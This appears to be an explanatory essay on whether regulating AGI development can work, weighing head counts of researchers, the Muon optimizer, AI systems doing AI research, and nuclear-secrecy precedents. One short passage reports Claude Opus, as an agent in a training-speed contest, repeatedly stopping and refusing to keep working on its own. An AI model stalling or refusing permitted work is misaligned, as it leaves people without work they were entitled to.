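# Can regulating AGI development work when so many people can contribute to building it?

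## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers and officials want governments to control how they do so, or to stop them. One objection is that such control cannot work because too many people have the skills to contribute, governments cannot watch them as they watch nuclear weapons engineers, and whatever these people learn spreads. Most parts of this objection were in print by 2012, before today's AI industry existed.

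### AGI and what goes into it

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten abilities that each count for 10% of a score. The systems of 2025 fell short of that standard, though they were far ahead of people on some tasks. A looser definition, which requires only that a system beat an educated adult at many separate tasks, would count current models as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rejects this definition because a system can meet it and still have serious gaps, for instance in long-term memory.

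A law against building AGI needs a test for whether a system is AGI. Many proposals instead target superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks.

Building a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) takes four inputs: compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute means both the computing work and the chips that do it. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-center AI chip. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. According to the online essay Keep the Future Human, a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models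 trained with more compute than that.

The inputs can partly replace one another. With a better algorithm, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Unlike chips, algorithms can also be memorized or published in a paper, and this difference matters throughout the debate.

### Regulating development, as against use

Rules on development govern who may build an AI system and how, while rules on use govern what a bank, a hospital or an army may do with a finished one. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of early proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expected that laws on AI applications would probably not turn into laws on basic AGI research.

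The mildest rules on development are registration and licensing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registration regimes for frontier models, which would give governments a legal footing for later rules. Other proposals would limit training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The strictest proposals call for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop dangerous advances but leave current AI applications in use. Their agreement sets FLOP thresholds for training, which inspectors would verify by tracking chips, and bans research that advances toward superintelligence.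 They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The objection that too many people can contribute is stronger against some of these regulations than others. A registration rule for the largest models has to cover only a few companies with enormous data centers, while a research ban has to cover anyone with a useful idea.

### The five premises

Few writers state the whole argument at once. Put together from its scattered parts, it runs as follows:

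1. Many people can contribute to building AGI.
2. Governments cannot watch them as they watch nuclear weapons engineers.
3. What these people learn spreads, and nobody can recall it.
4. Knowledge that has spread lowers the compute needed, so control of hardware weakens.
5. A regime that misses some builders fails.

Premise 4 is a response to the objection that regulators could control chips instead of people. If methods keep improving and spreading, a stock of chips that is harmless this year may be enough to build something dangerous in a few years. How fast that happens is an empirical question, and if it happens slowly enough, chip control would stay useful for a long time even if all the other premises were true.

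Premise 5 differs in kind from the other four, which, if true, show that some AGI development will escape control but not that imperfect regulation is worthless. Someone could accept all four and still favor regulation.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument's best-known source is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a magazine essay by a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three newer technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which covered intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to need large-scale activity. The newer technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy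 wrote, and ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, need no mining or refining and can be copied freely.

That is nearly all of premise 3, but Joy was arguing for control. He wanted humanity to give up certain lines of research, and he was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. He called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one." He thought it would be harder the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work, and in commercial technologies the two are closely alike. Inspectors would therefore need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations.

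Ten years later McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, used Joy's facts to argue against Joy's conclusion. In *Accelerating AI*, he argued that verification would be far harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb relies on few technologies, whereas many routes lead to AGI ("strong AI" in his terms) and researchers will probably find more. A bomb also requires infrastructure that most groups other than states lack the means to build. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," McGinnis wrote, and institutions no richer than colleges were doing it. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the resulting inventions could earn so much money.

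McGinnis also gave reasons why Joy's oath would fail. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would not let their military researchers honor it, and private industry would pay others to ignore it. His last reason, the most relevant to premise 1, is that even a scientist who wanted to comply could not, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI. If that is right, a regulator cannot list the people to watch.

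The garage claim is about research, and McGinnis limited his point about domestic enforcement to "current levels of technology." Someone can still have a useful idea in a garage, but they can't train a frontier model there at the scale of the 10^26 FLOP run above.

The economist James Miller expressed the same worry through a fictional scene in *Singularity Rising* (Miller 2012). A US president briefs his generals on a Chinese AGI program, which the CIA has little hope of penetrating because it consists of twenty software engineers. He considers proposing mutual inspection but drops the idea, since each side would set up a fake program for the other to watch and continue the real one in secret. So he orders his own team to proceed quickly. Miller posted the scene in an online discussion, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, where a commenter feared that AGI might eventually require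 "nothing beyond a few programmers in a few rooms running code."

That story depends mostly on the number twenty. In another of Miller's scenarios, the Chinese effort is large enough for American spies to locate, and the president orders it bombed. So by Miller's account, whether a rival can hide depends on how big a project has to be.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave the fullest early case against a ban. They had a stake in the matter, since they were building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog. They argued that a ban would fail both before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is close. Before that moment, no government would give up the economic benefits of ordinary AI over a speculative danger. Governments also couldn't tell harmless AI from early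 AGI, since even a workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI and reached no definite conclusion. After the Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be too obvious to give up. Engineers would work faster than diplomats could negotiate, and monitoring would be "next to impossible," partly because AI research, unlike nuclear testing, leaves no physical traces that foreign governments can detect from afar.

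They made an exception for the case where severe technical bottlenecks stalled progress after the Sputnik moment, which might give states time to build a treaty system like the nuclear one. Otherwise, they thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would move the work from cooperating countries to "rogue nations" that cared less about ethics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, makes a version of this argument with China as the rogue nation. It claims that Americans would more or less obey an AI treaty and that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not. Its evidence consists of analogies to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet arms control.

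None of these early texts emphasizes premise 4. Joy and McGinnis expected better chips to make computing power abundant anyway, so they had little reason to ask whether better methods would undermine hardware controls. The idea is clearer in a post by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts. She observed that large organizations make most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams follow closely and reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Openness in the field spreads the knowledge quickly, and she doubted that the large organizations could protect their software from a determined thief. She worried that very many people would be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe one. In response, she called for work on security and secrecy, which makes sense only if the spread of knowledge can be slowed.

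The main early reply came from Sotala and Yampolskiy. They repeated the claim that AGI is easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, but pointed out that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They offered this as a plausible guess, without figures. Still, it addresses the right premise. McGinnis and Miller were describing AI research when it was cheap, and the reply is that leading research need not stay cheap. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer argued along similar lines in 2015. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, he thought that the growing role of governments and large corporations left AI research open to regulation. His article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* pointed to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Baidu, which were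 already buying start-ups and poaching one another's researchers.

Outsiders may not be able to tell what work is being done inside a large AI project, even when the investment is visible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* applies premise 2 to these giant projects and warns that the United States and China are both prone to misjudge each other's most advanced work. So the reply based on cost makes the scenario of twenty hidden engineers less plausible, but it doesn't settle how much an outsider can learn about a visible data center.

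### What it would mean for regulation to work

People on both sides of this debate often say that regulation will or will not "work" without saying what it would achieve. Working could mean permanently preventing anyone from building AGI (or superintelligence, if that is the target), delaying its development, or keeping the number of capable builders small, whether or not those few go ahead.

American secrecy about the atomic bomb delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat but did not prevent it. Soviet spies got into the wartime project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Still, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) notes that the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years. Secrecy explains only part of that gap, because Soviet engineers also had to obtain uranium and build reactors, but they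 would presumably have moved faster if they had known everything the Americans knew. The treaties, alliances and export controls that came later helped keep the number of countries with nuclear weapons small, and *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls this wider system imperfect but remarkably successful.

Whether premise 5 holds depends on the regime's goal. If the goal is permanent prevention, the premise is nearly true by definition, because the regime fails if even one builder it missed succeeds. If the goal is delay, a missed builder matters only if it can move nearly as fast as the builders the regime stopped. If the goal is to keep the number of builders small, the regime can miss two or three and still largely succeed.

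Goertzel and Pitt conceded in passing that a ban on AGI research would slow development "somewhat" even if it were violated. They objected that the ban would push the research toward rogue nations. A delay that holds back only careful developers could leave the world worse off than no delay, so it matters who is delayed as well as for how long.

There is also a serious reason to hold premise 5 in its strict form. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that even one nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. If a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm, reducing the number of builders does not by itself ensure safety, and delay helps only if people use the time to learn how to build such a system safely or to close gaps in the regulations. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favored regulation. They considered an AGI arms race among the worst possible outcomes and noted that states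 had managed to regulate many other technologies internationally.

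## How many people can contribute

Premise 1, that many people can contribute to building AGI, conflates four abilities. The first is finding a new method, such as a way of training that needs less compute. The second is building a frontier model with known methods, which means running tens of thousands of chips on one training run for weeks or months and deciding what to use them for. The third is reproducing a model that somebody else has already built, which far more people can do, especially if the model is old. The fourth is adapting a released model by training it a little further on one's own data, which a very large number of people can do.

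Reproducing existing AI work gets easier every year. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. By May 2024, a free program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy and other volunteers could train a model to match its smallest version in 45 minutes on one machine with eight H100s, according to the record table of *modded-nanogpt*, a public contest to do this faster. AI systems can now do some of this work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can replicate a published paper's results when given its code and data. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports a success rate of roughly 20% in 2024 and near the maximum fifteen months later. Rebuilding a frontier model is much harder, since its developer usually publishes neither the code nor the data.

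Reproducing GPT-2 or adapting a downloaded model doesn't bring AGI much closer. These abilities become important to a regulator once somebody has built a dangerous model and others can get its recipe or parameters. Until then, the people who matter most are those who can find new methods or build frontier models.

### What the head counts measure

Scher and colleagues, whose proposed halt includes a research ban, needed to know how many researchers it would affect. They collected estimates that run from hundreds to tens of millions:

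| Group | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, plus an interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI lab |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, which sum to 2,708, plus an allowance for other companies |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No stated source |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About a million | Staff totals of ten companies, which sum to 896,000 |
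| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of a popular machine learning course, 47 million professional software developers |

The two smallest figures are about building frontier models. Luan said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop one. That is one executive's judgment, and it concerns trust as much as skill. The number is also small partly because chips are scarce. People learn to direct enormous training runs by working on them, and few organizations can afford any. The number would presumably grow if more organizations had the hardware.

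The 5,000 figure has a firmer basis, though it is still rough. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 559. The three Chinese reports list far fewer, with 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their contributors to be counted, so Scher and colleagues nearly doubled the total to cover them and any others. Companies may differ in whom they credit (Google alone supplies 42% of the names), and the lists leave out anyone who has left the field but could return. The figure could plausibly be off by a factor of two, but an error by a factor of a hundred would be surprising.

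The Chinese lists also help indicate how many people a project needs. A regulator has to watch everyone who is able to build a frontier model, but whether a secret project can stay secret depends on how many people it must employ. A team of fewer than 200 credited people is larger than the twenty engineers in Miller's story, but its size alone would not give the project away, and the data center would be harder to hide than the staff.

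Conference attendance is the closest thing to a measure of how many people might find a new method, but it is a poor one. Many attendees are students, recruiters, or people working on narrow applications, and someone who goes to two conferences may be counted twice. Some people with good ideas never go. The hardware figure doesn't measure any of the four abilities. More than half of it comes from the total staff of Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones, and Scher and colleagues themselves suspect that only a few thousand chip researchers are crucial. The largest figure covers people who could adapt a released model or, with some effort, reproduce a small old one. Someone who has finished an introductory course can do that but can't run a frontier training project.

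*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) later gave tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development, and described the skills needed to advance the frontier as rare. Scher favors a halt, and a small number makes a halt look more practical, but the evidence does suggest that the people who build frontier models number in the thousands. There is much less evidence about how many people find new methods.

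The number of people a rule would affect depends on what it restricts. Licensing the largest training runs would affect a few companies and perhaps 5,000 technical staff. A ban on research into better training methods would affect at least tens of thousands of people, with no clear upper limit, and a rule against adapting released models would affect millions. These figures describe the present, and a halt that lasted for decades would also have to deal with people who are now in school.

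### An optimizer from a speed contest

Muon, an optimizer, shows what someone can contribute without a frontier developer's resources. An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after each batch of data. The usual choice had been AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, based on that parameter's own history. Muon instead treats each matrix of parameters as a whole (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

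Muon, the method Jordan and colleagues developed, keeps a running average of recent gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. For a matrix of parameters, this average is a matrix M that factors as M = USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the strength of each direction. Muon discards S and updates the parameters along UVᵀ, so it takes equally large steps in directions where the recent signal was weak and where it was strong. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it, which adds less than 3% to running time. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon improves sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data, by more than 30%.

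The Muon optimizer was developed in the modded-nanogpt contest. Entrants train a model with 124 million parameters until its error in predicting a public collection of web text falls to 3.28, the level of Karpathy's GPT-2 reproduction. The fastest run on eight H100s holds the record. Muon first cut the record on October 4, 2024, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A refinement a week later cut it to 22.3 minutes.

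This takes very little computing. If the chips run at 40% of their peak rate, 24.9 minutes on eight H100s comes to about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 20 million times less than a 10^26 FLOP run. Finding the method took many runs, but each was cheap. Jordan and colleagues also mention a model that matched the largest version of GPT-2 for $175 of compute. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000 at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, but a contestant can rent them by the hour.

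Even the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would permit such hardware. It allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Only its research ban would cover work like Muon. McGinnis had argued that scientists could not comply with such a ban because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI. Nobody could have predicted Muon in particular, but a regulator could easily have predicted that a contest to train language models faster would produce faster ways of training them. It is harder to predict which discoveries in mathematics or neuroscience will advance AI, because their connection to it may appear only later.

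Adapting Muon to large models required a company. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published a version of Muon for larger models in February 2025 and used a further revision to train Kimi K2, which it released that July. K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 32 billion are active at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 600,000 times as much as the contest run. To make Muon work on larger models, Moonshot's engineers had to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and adjust the size of the updates. For K2 they also added a step that stops some of the model's internal values from growing out of control.

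Researchers still disagree about how much Muon helps at large scale. A set of online reading notes, also titled *Muon*, cites a comparison by Wen and colleagues (2025) that tuned AdamW, the competing method, more carefully. They found Muon 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of up to 520 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, and they projected that the advantage would vanish at 7 billion or more. But Moonshot, with far more money at stake, chose Muon for a much larger model. Nobody could have resolved this disagreement on eight H100s. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and that researchers need larger experiments to find out which ones.

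So people without frontier hardware can find a method that a leading developer wants, but they depend on that developer to learn how useful the method is. We also can't infer from one famous success how often this happens. The contest has produced a long series of improvements since Muon. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits Sebastian Müller with the idea for one of them, which lets the model subtract part of its earlier layers' output just before it makes a prediction. Many of these improvements may be useful only for very small models trained for a few minutes.

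A method like Muon does little immediate harm to a regime that limits large training runs, because the people who found it can't use it at scale. But such methods would still accumulate during a halt, and anyone who later broke the rules with a large stock of chips could use all of these methods at once.

### AI systems as contributors

All of these counts assume that researchers are people, which became doubtful in 2026. Even the speed contest has had AI entrants. Prime Intellect, an AI developer, ran AI agents on a track where entrants can change only the optimizer and its settings, with mixed results. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped and refused to keep working on its own, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours on small variations of the same settings.

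AI does far more inside the leading companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that the AI did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none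 was fully autonomous.

Anthropic sells Claude, and Claude did the grading, so the 26% deserves some caution. It also measures a share of the work, while progress may come mostly from a few decisions that people still make. If the grading was consistent, the increase since February is more informative than the 26% itself.

Outside measurements support this for some kinds of work. The nonprofit METR tests how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what those tasks could measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added far longer tasks in *AI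 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that public models were still improving fast, though the improvement was getting harder to measure. Models did much worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction also depends on judgment, so AI is adding labor fastest in implementing, testing and optimizing ideas, and more slowly in deciding which ideas to pursue.

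METR also spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes a company statement describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The speedup came mainly from AI that helped human researchers. According to Globaia, METR concluded that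 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

A doubled pace implies a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates the increase with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The model assumes that researchers find better methods at a rate proportional to √(L × C), where L is research labor and C is the compute available for experiments. To double overall progress while compute grows no faster than before, researchers have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, very uncertainly, because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. She doubts that the company could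 have achieved this by hiring, however many people it added, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done in an hour as one person.

If that is even roughly right, the number of people becomes a less and less reliable measure of how much research is going on. A person takes years to train and can work in only one place at a time, while a developer with a capable model can start another copy in minutes, and each copy begins with everything the original had learned. The number of researchers then depends on the supply of chips and can multiply without any hiring. Scher adds that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

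Copies also make small projects more dangerous. Twenty engineers who each worked ten times as fast would supply about as much labor as the teams credited with DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. Miller's story of a hidden AGI program looked dated once frontier models took hundreds of people to build, but this speedup would make its staffing plausible again.

The twenty engineers would still need a strong model and somewhere to run it. The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested are publicly available, so in principle any customer can rent one, but the developer can monitor customers who use a model on its servers and cut off their access. Developers can also keep their best models for themselves. If a developer released the parameters of a model this capable, or a thief took them, the developer could no longer monitor its use or withhold it, and chips would be the main limit.

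That limit could be severe. Under Cotra's formula, a group with as many human researchers as a leading company but only a hundredth of its chips finds new methods a tenth as fast, because √(1/100) is 1/10. If AI copies do all the research instead, the group can run only a hundredth as many copies, so both L and C are a hundredth of the company's, and it finds new methods a hundredth as fast. In this model, replacing people with AI makes chips more important. Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally is a simplification, and Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. But chips would become more important whatever the exact weights, as long as the copies need chips in proportion to their number.

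How many can contribute depends on how many chips a useful copy of an AI system needs. Scher is most worried about smaller models that can run on consumer hardware, because people could run many copies of them without a data center. The measures he lists for enforcing a research ban include preventing the development and spread of AI systems that can do AI research.

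## How nuclear weapons engineers are monitored, and where AI differs

Premise 2 is that governments cannot monitor AI researchers the way they monitor nuclear weapons engineers. Some governments monitor their weapons engineers closely, but they also control weapons information, the materials used in weapons and the facilities that make those materials. The strictest international controls apply to materials and facilities. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons rarely say which of these controls they mean.

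### Workers in the American weapons program

The US Department of Energy owns the laboratories and factories that design and build American nuclear weapons, and contractors run them. In 2022, more than 13,000 federal employees and 120,000 contractor staff had authorized access to the department's facilities and networks, according to *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO. Many of these people do no weapons work. Anyone who needs sensitive nuclear information or material must first get a special security clearance, and a significant share of the staff have one. Cleared people who want to publish something about their classified field must submit it for government review, and they must still protect secrets after they leave the job.

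Many of the cleared staff are also in the Human Reliability Program (HRP). *General requirements for HRP certification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each participant to hold a Q clearance, the department's highest level, and to pass a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year. The department tests participants for drugs and alcohol at random at least once every twelve months, and people in some positions may have to take a polygraph test. If officials have any doubt about a participant, they must decide against that person.

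The *Human Reliability Program* protects physical things more than knowledge, though it is probably the kind of monitoring people imagine when they say that governments watch nuclear engineers. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define "access" as being close to, or in control of, a nuclear explosive or a large quantity of bomb-usable material, and most of the listed jobs involve handling, moving or guarding one or the other. A physicist who only designs weapons on a computer isn't automatically covered, but officials can add other positions that could cause serious damage. Before they nominate one, they must look for stricter physical or administrative controls that would make the designation unnecessary, and use those instead where practicable.

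Even this system has gaps. GAO found in 2023 that the department's insider threat program still lacked seven required measures more than eight years after the department set it up. The department also did not formally track its responses to nearly 50 findings and recommendations from outside reviewers. It agreed with GAO's recommendations and described plans to carry them out.

The size of the program matters for premise 2 because the department vets far more people than the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues estimate for the top AI companies. A government could therefore probably vet the staff of frontier developers, if it had the legal authority and the companies cooperated. Vetting the tens of thousands of people who might find a new method would be much harder, because most of them don't work at a handful of guarded sites.

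### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

Clearances and drug tests work on people who want to keep their jobs. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists had plummeting salaries and little money for research. They could also leave for any country, including those trying to build weapons of mass destruction, as PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* describes. Western governments could not monitor them all, so they offered the scientists other work.

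The main channel was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create it in 1992, and the agreement took provisional effect in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The center paid weapons scientists to do civilian research in fields such as environmental protection and nuclear safety. In 2010 it awarded $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, or about $2,300 each. After about two decades, the center reported more than 2,700 projects and grants to over 75,000 scientists, not all of whom had worked on weapons.

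Nobody can know how many scientists would have sold their skills without this money. The best evidence is Ball and Gerber's survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. That is encouraging, but scientists who would consider such a job might not take it, and those who sought Western grants may already have been friendlier to the West.

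In the mid-1990s, the US National Academies reviewed the center and judged it inexpensive and successful. They also noted that most of the scientists it funded still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending some of their time on weapons research. The center also depended on its host, Russia, which decided in 2010 to withdraw. The Moscow office closed in 2015.

### The Khan network

The worst known failure to control people with nuclear expertise began at a civilian company. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European firm that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and collected the names of suppliers. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and later led the program that enriched uranium for the country's bombs. From the late 1980s he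 and a network of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a weapon design. The network collapsed only after Western governments intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

The Dutch authorities had noticed Khan early. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that they had been ready to arrest him in 1975 but that the CIA had asked them to let him go so that it could follow him. If Lubbers was right, governments were watching Khan and failed to act.

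Khan's career is good evidence for premise 3, that what people learn spreads and nobody can take it back. One employee with fairly ordinary access took away knowledge that ended up in four countries. But his customers still had a lot of work left. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but had not got an enrichment plant working when it gave up the program in 2003. Iran began buying in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Both had the designs long before they could have had the material for a bomb.

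### Born secret

The US government interprets the Atomic Energy Act to mean that information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government has declassified it. This applies even if that person doesn't work for the government and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified."

The born-secret rule had its one serious court test in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. The magazine, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge barred publication. In September a newspaper printed similar information in a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had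 followed the case. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional. The lawsuit delayed the article by about eight months and drew far more people to the subject.

Fifteen years earlier, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had begun an experiment to find out how much a country could do without access to secrets. In the spring of 1964, it asked two physicists with new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from public literature alone. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb, and the National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about it. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's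 computers but not classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have given something away. They also needed Q clearances, because anything they worked out would be born secret.

The physicists finished their design in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work. A State Department notice that year described it as workable. According to Dobson, James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang" of the same order as Hiroshima. Many people have concluded that by the 1960s there was little left to keep secret.

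Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, disputes that conclusion in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He points out that censors removed nearly all of the technical evaluation from the public version of the report. In what remains, Livermore's reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Frank's remark about the bang is a recollection from decades later. Wellerstein thinks we have no evidence that the design would have worked, though it may have. The favorable verdicts are still some evidence that it would, since the officials who gave them could learn much more than the public can. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Livermore had chosen these three carefully, and they ranked in the top quarter of American physics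 PhDs.

Even with a sound design on paper, most of the work of building a nuclear weapon remains. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that making weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and contact with experts and that written instructions do not convey. For example, designers learn from tests and senior colleagues which calculations to trust. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if one generation of designers retired without training another, the skill would fade, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

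Britain's experience fits their argument. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime American weapons laboratory, and some of them led the British program. The program still took more than five years to get from the government's decision in January 1947 to the first test in October 1952. Some of that time went into building reactors to make plutonium, so missing skill can't explain all of it.

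The Nth Country Experiment and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument are compatible. A few capable people with a good library can get surprisingly far in designing a weapon on paper, but building a working one takes fissile material and many more people with practical experience. An appendix to the Livermore report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million (close to $600 million in today's money) and need several hundred people to run it, compared with the three who had worked on the design.

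### Inspectors and fissile material

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, tracks it through a system called safeguards. Countries declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors check these declarations against their own measurements, put seals on containers and equipment, and review footage from cameras they installed.

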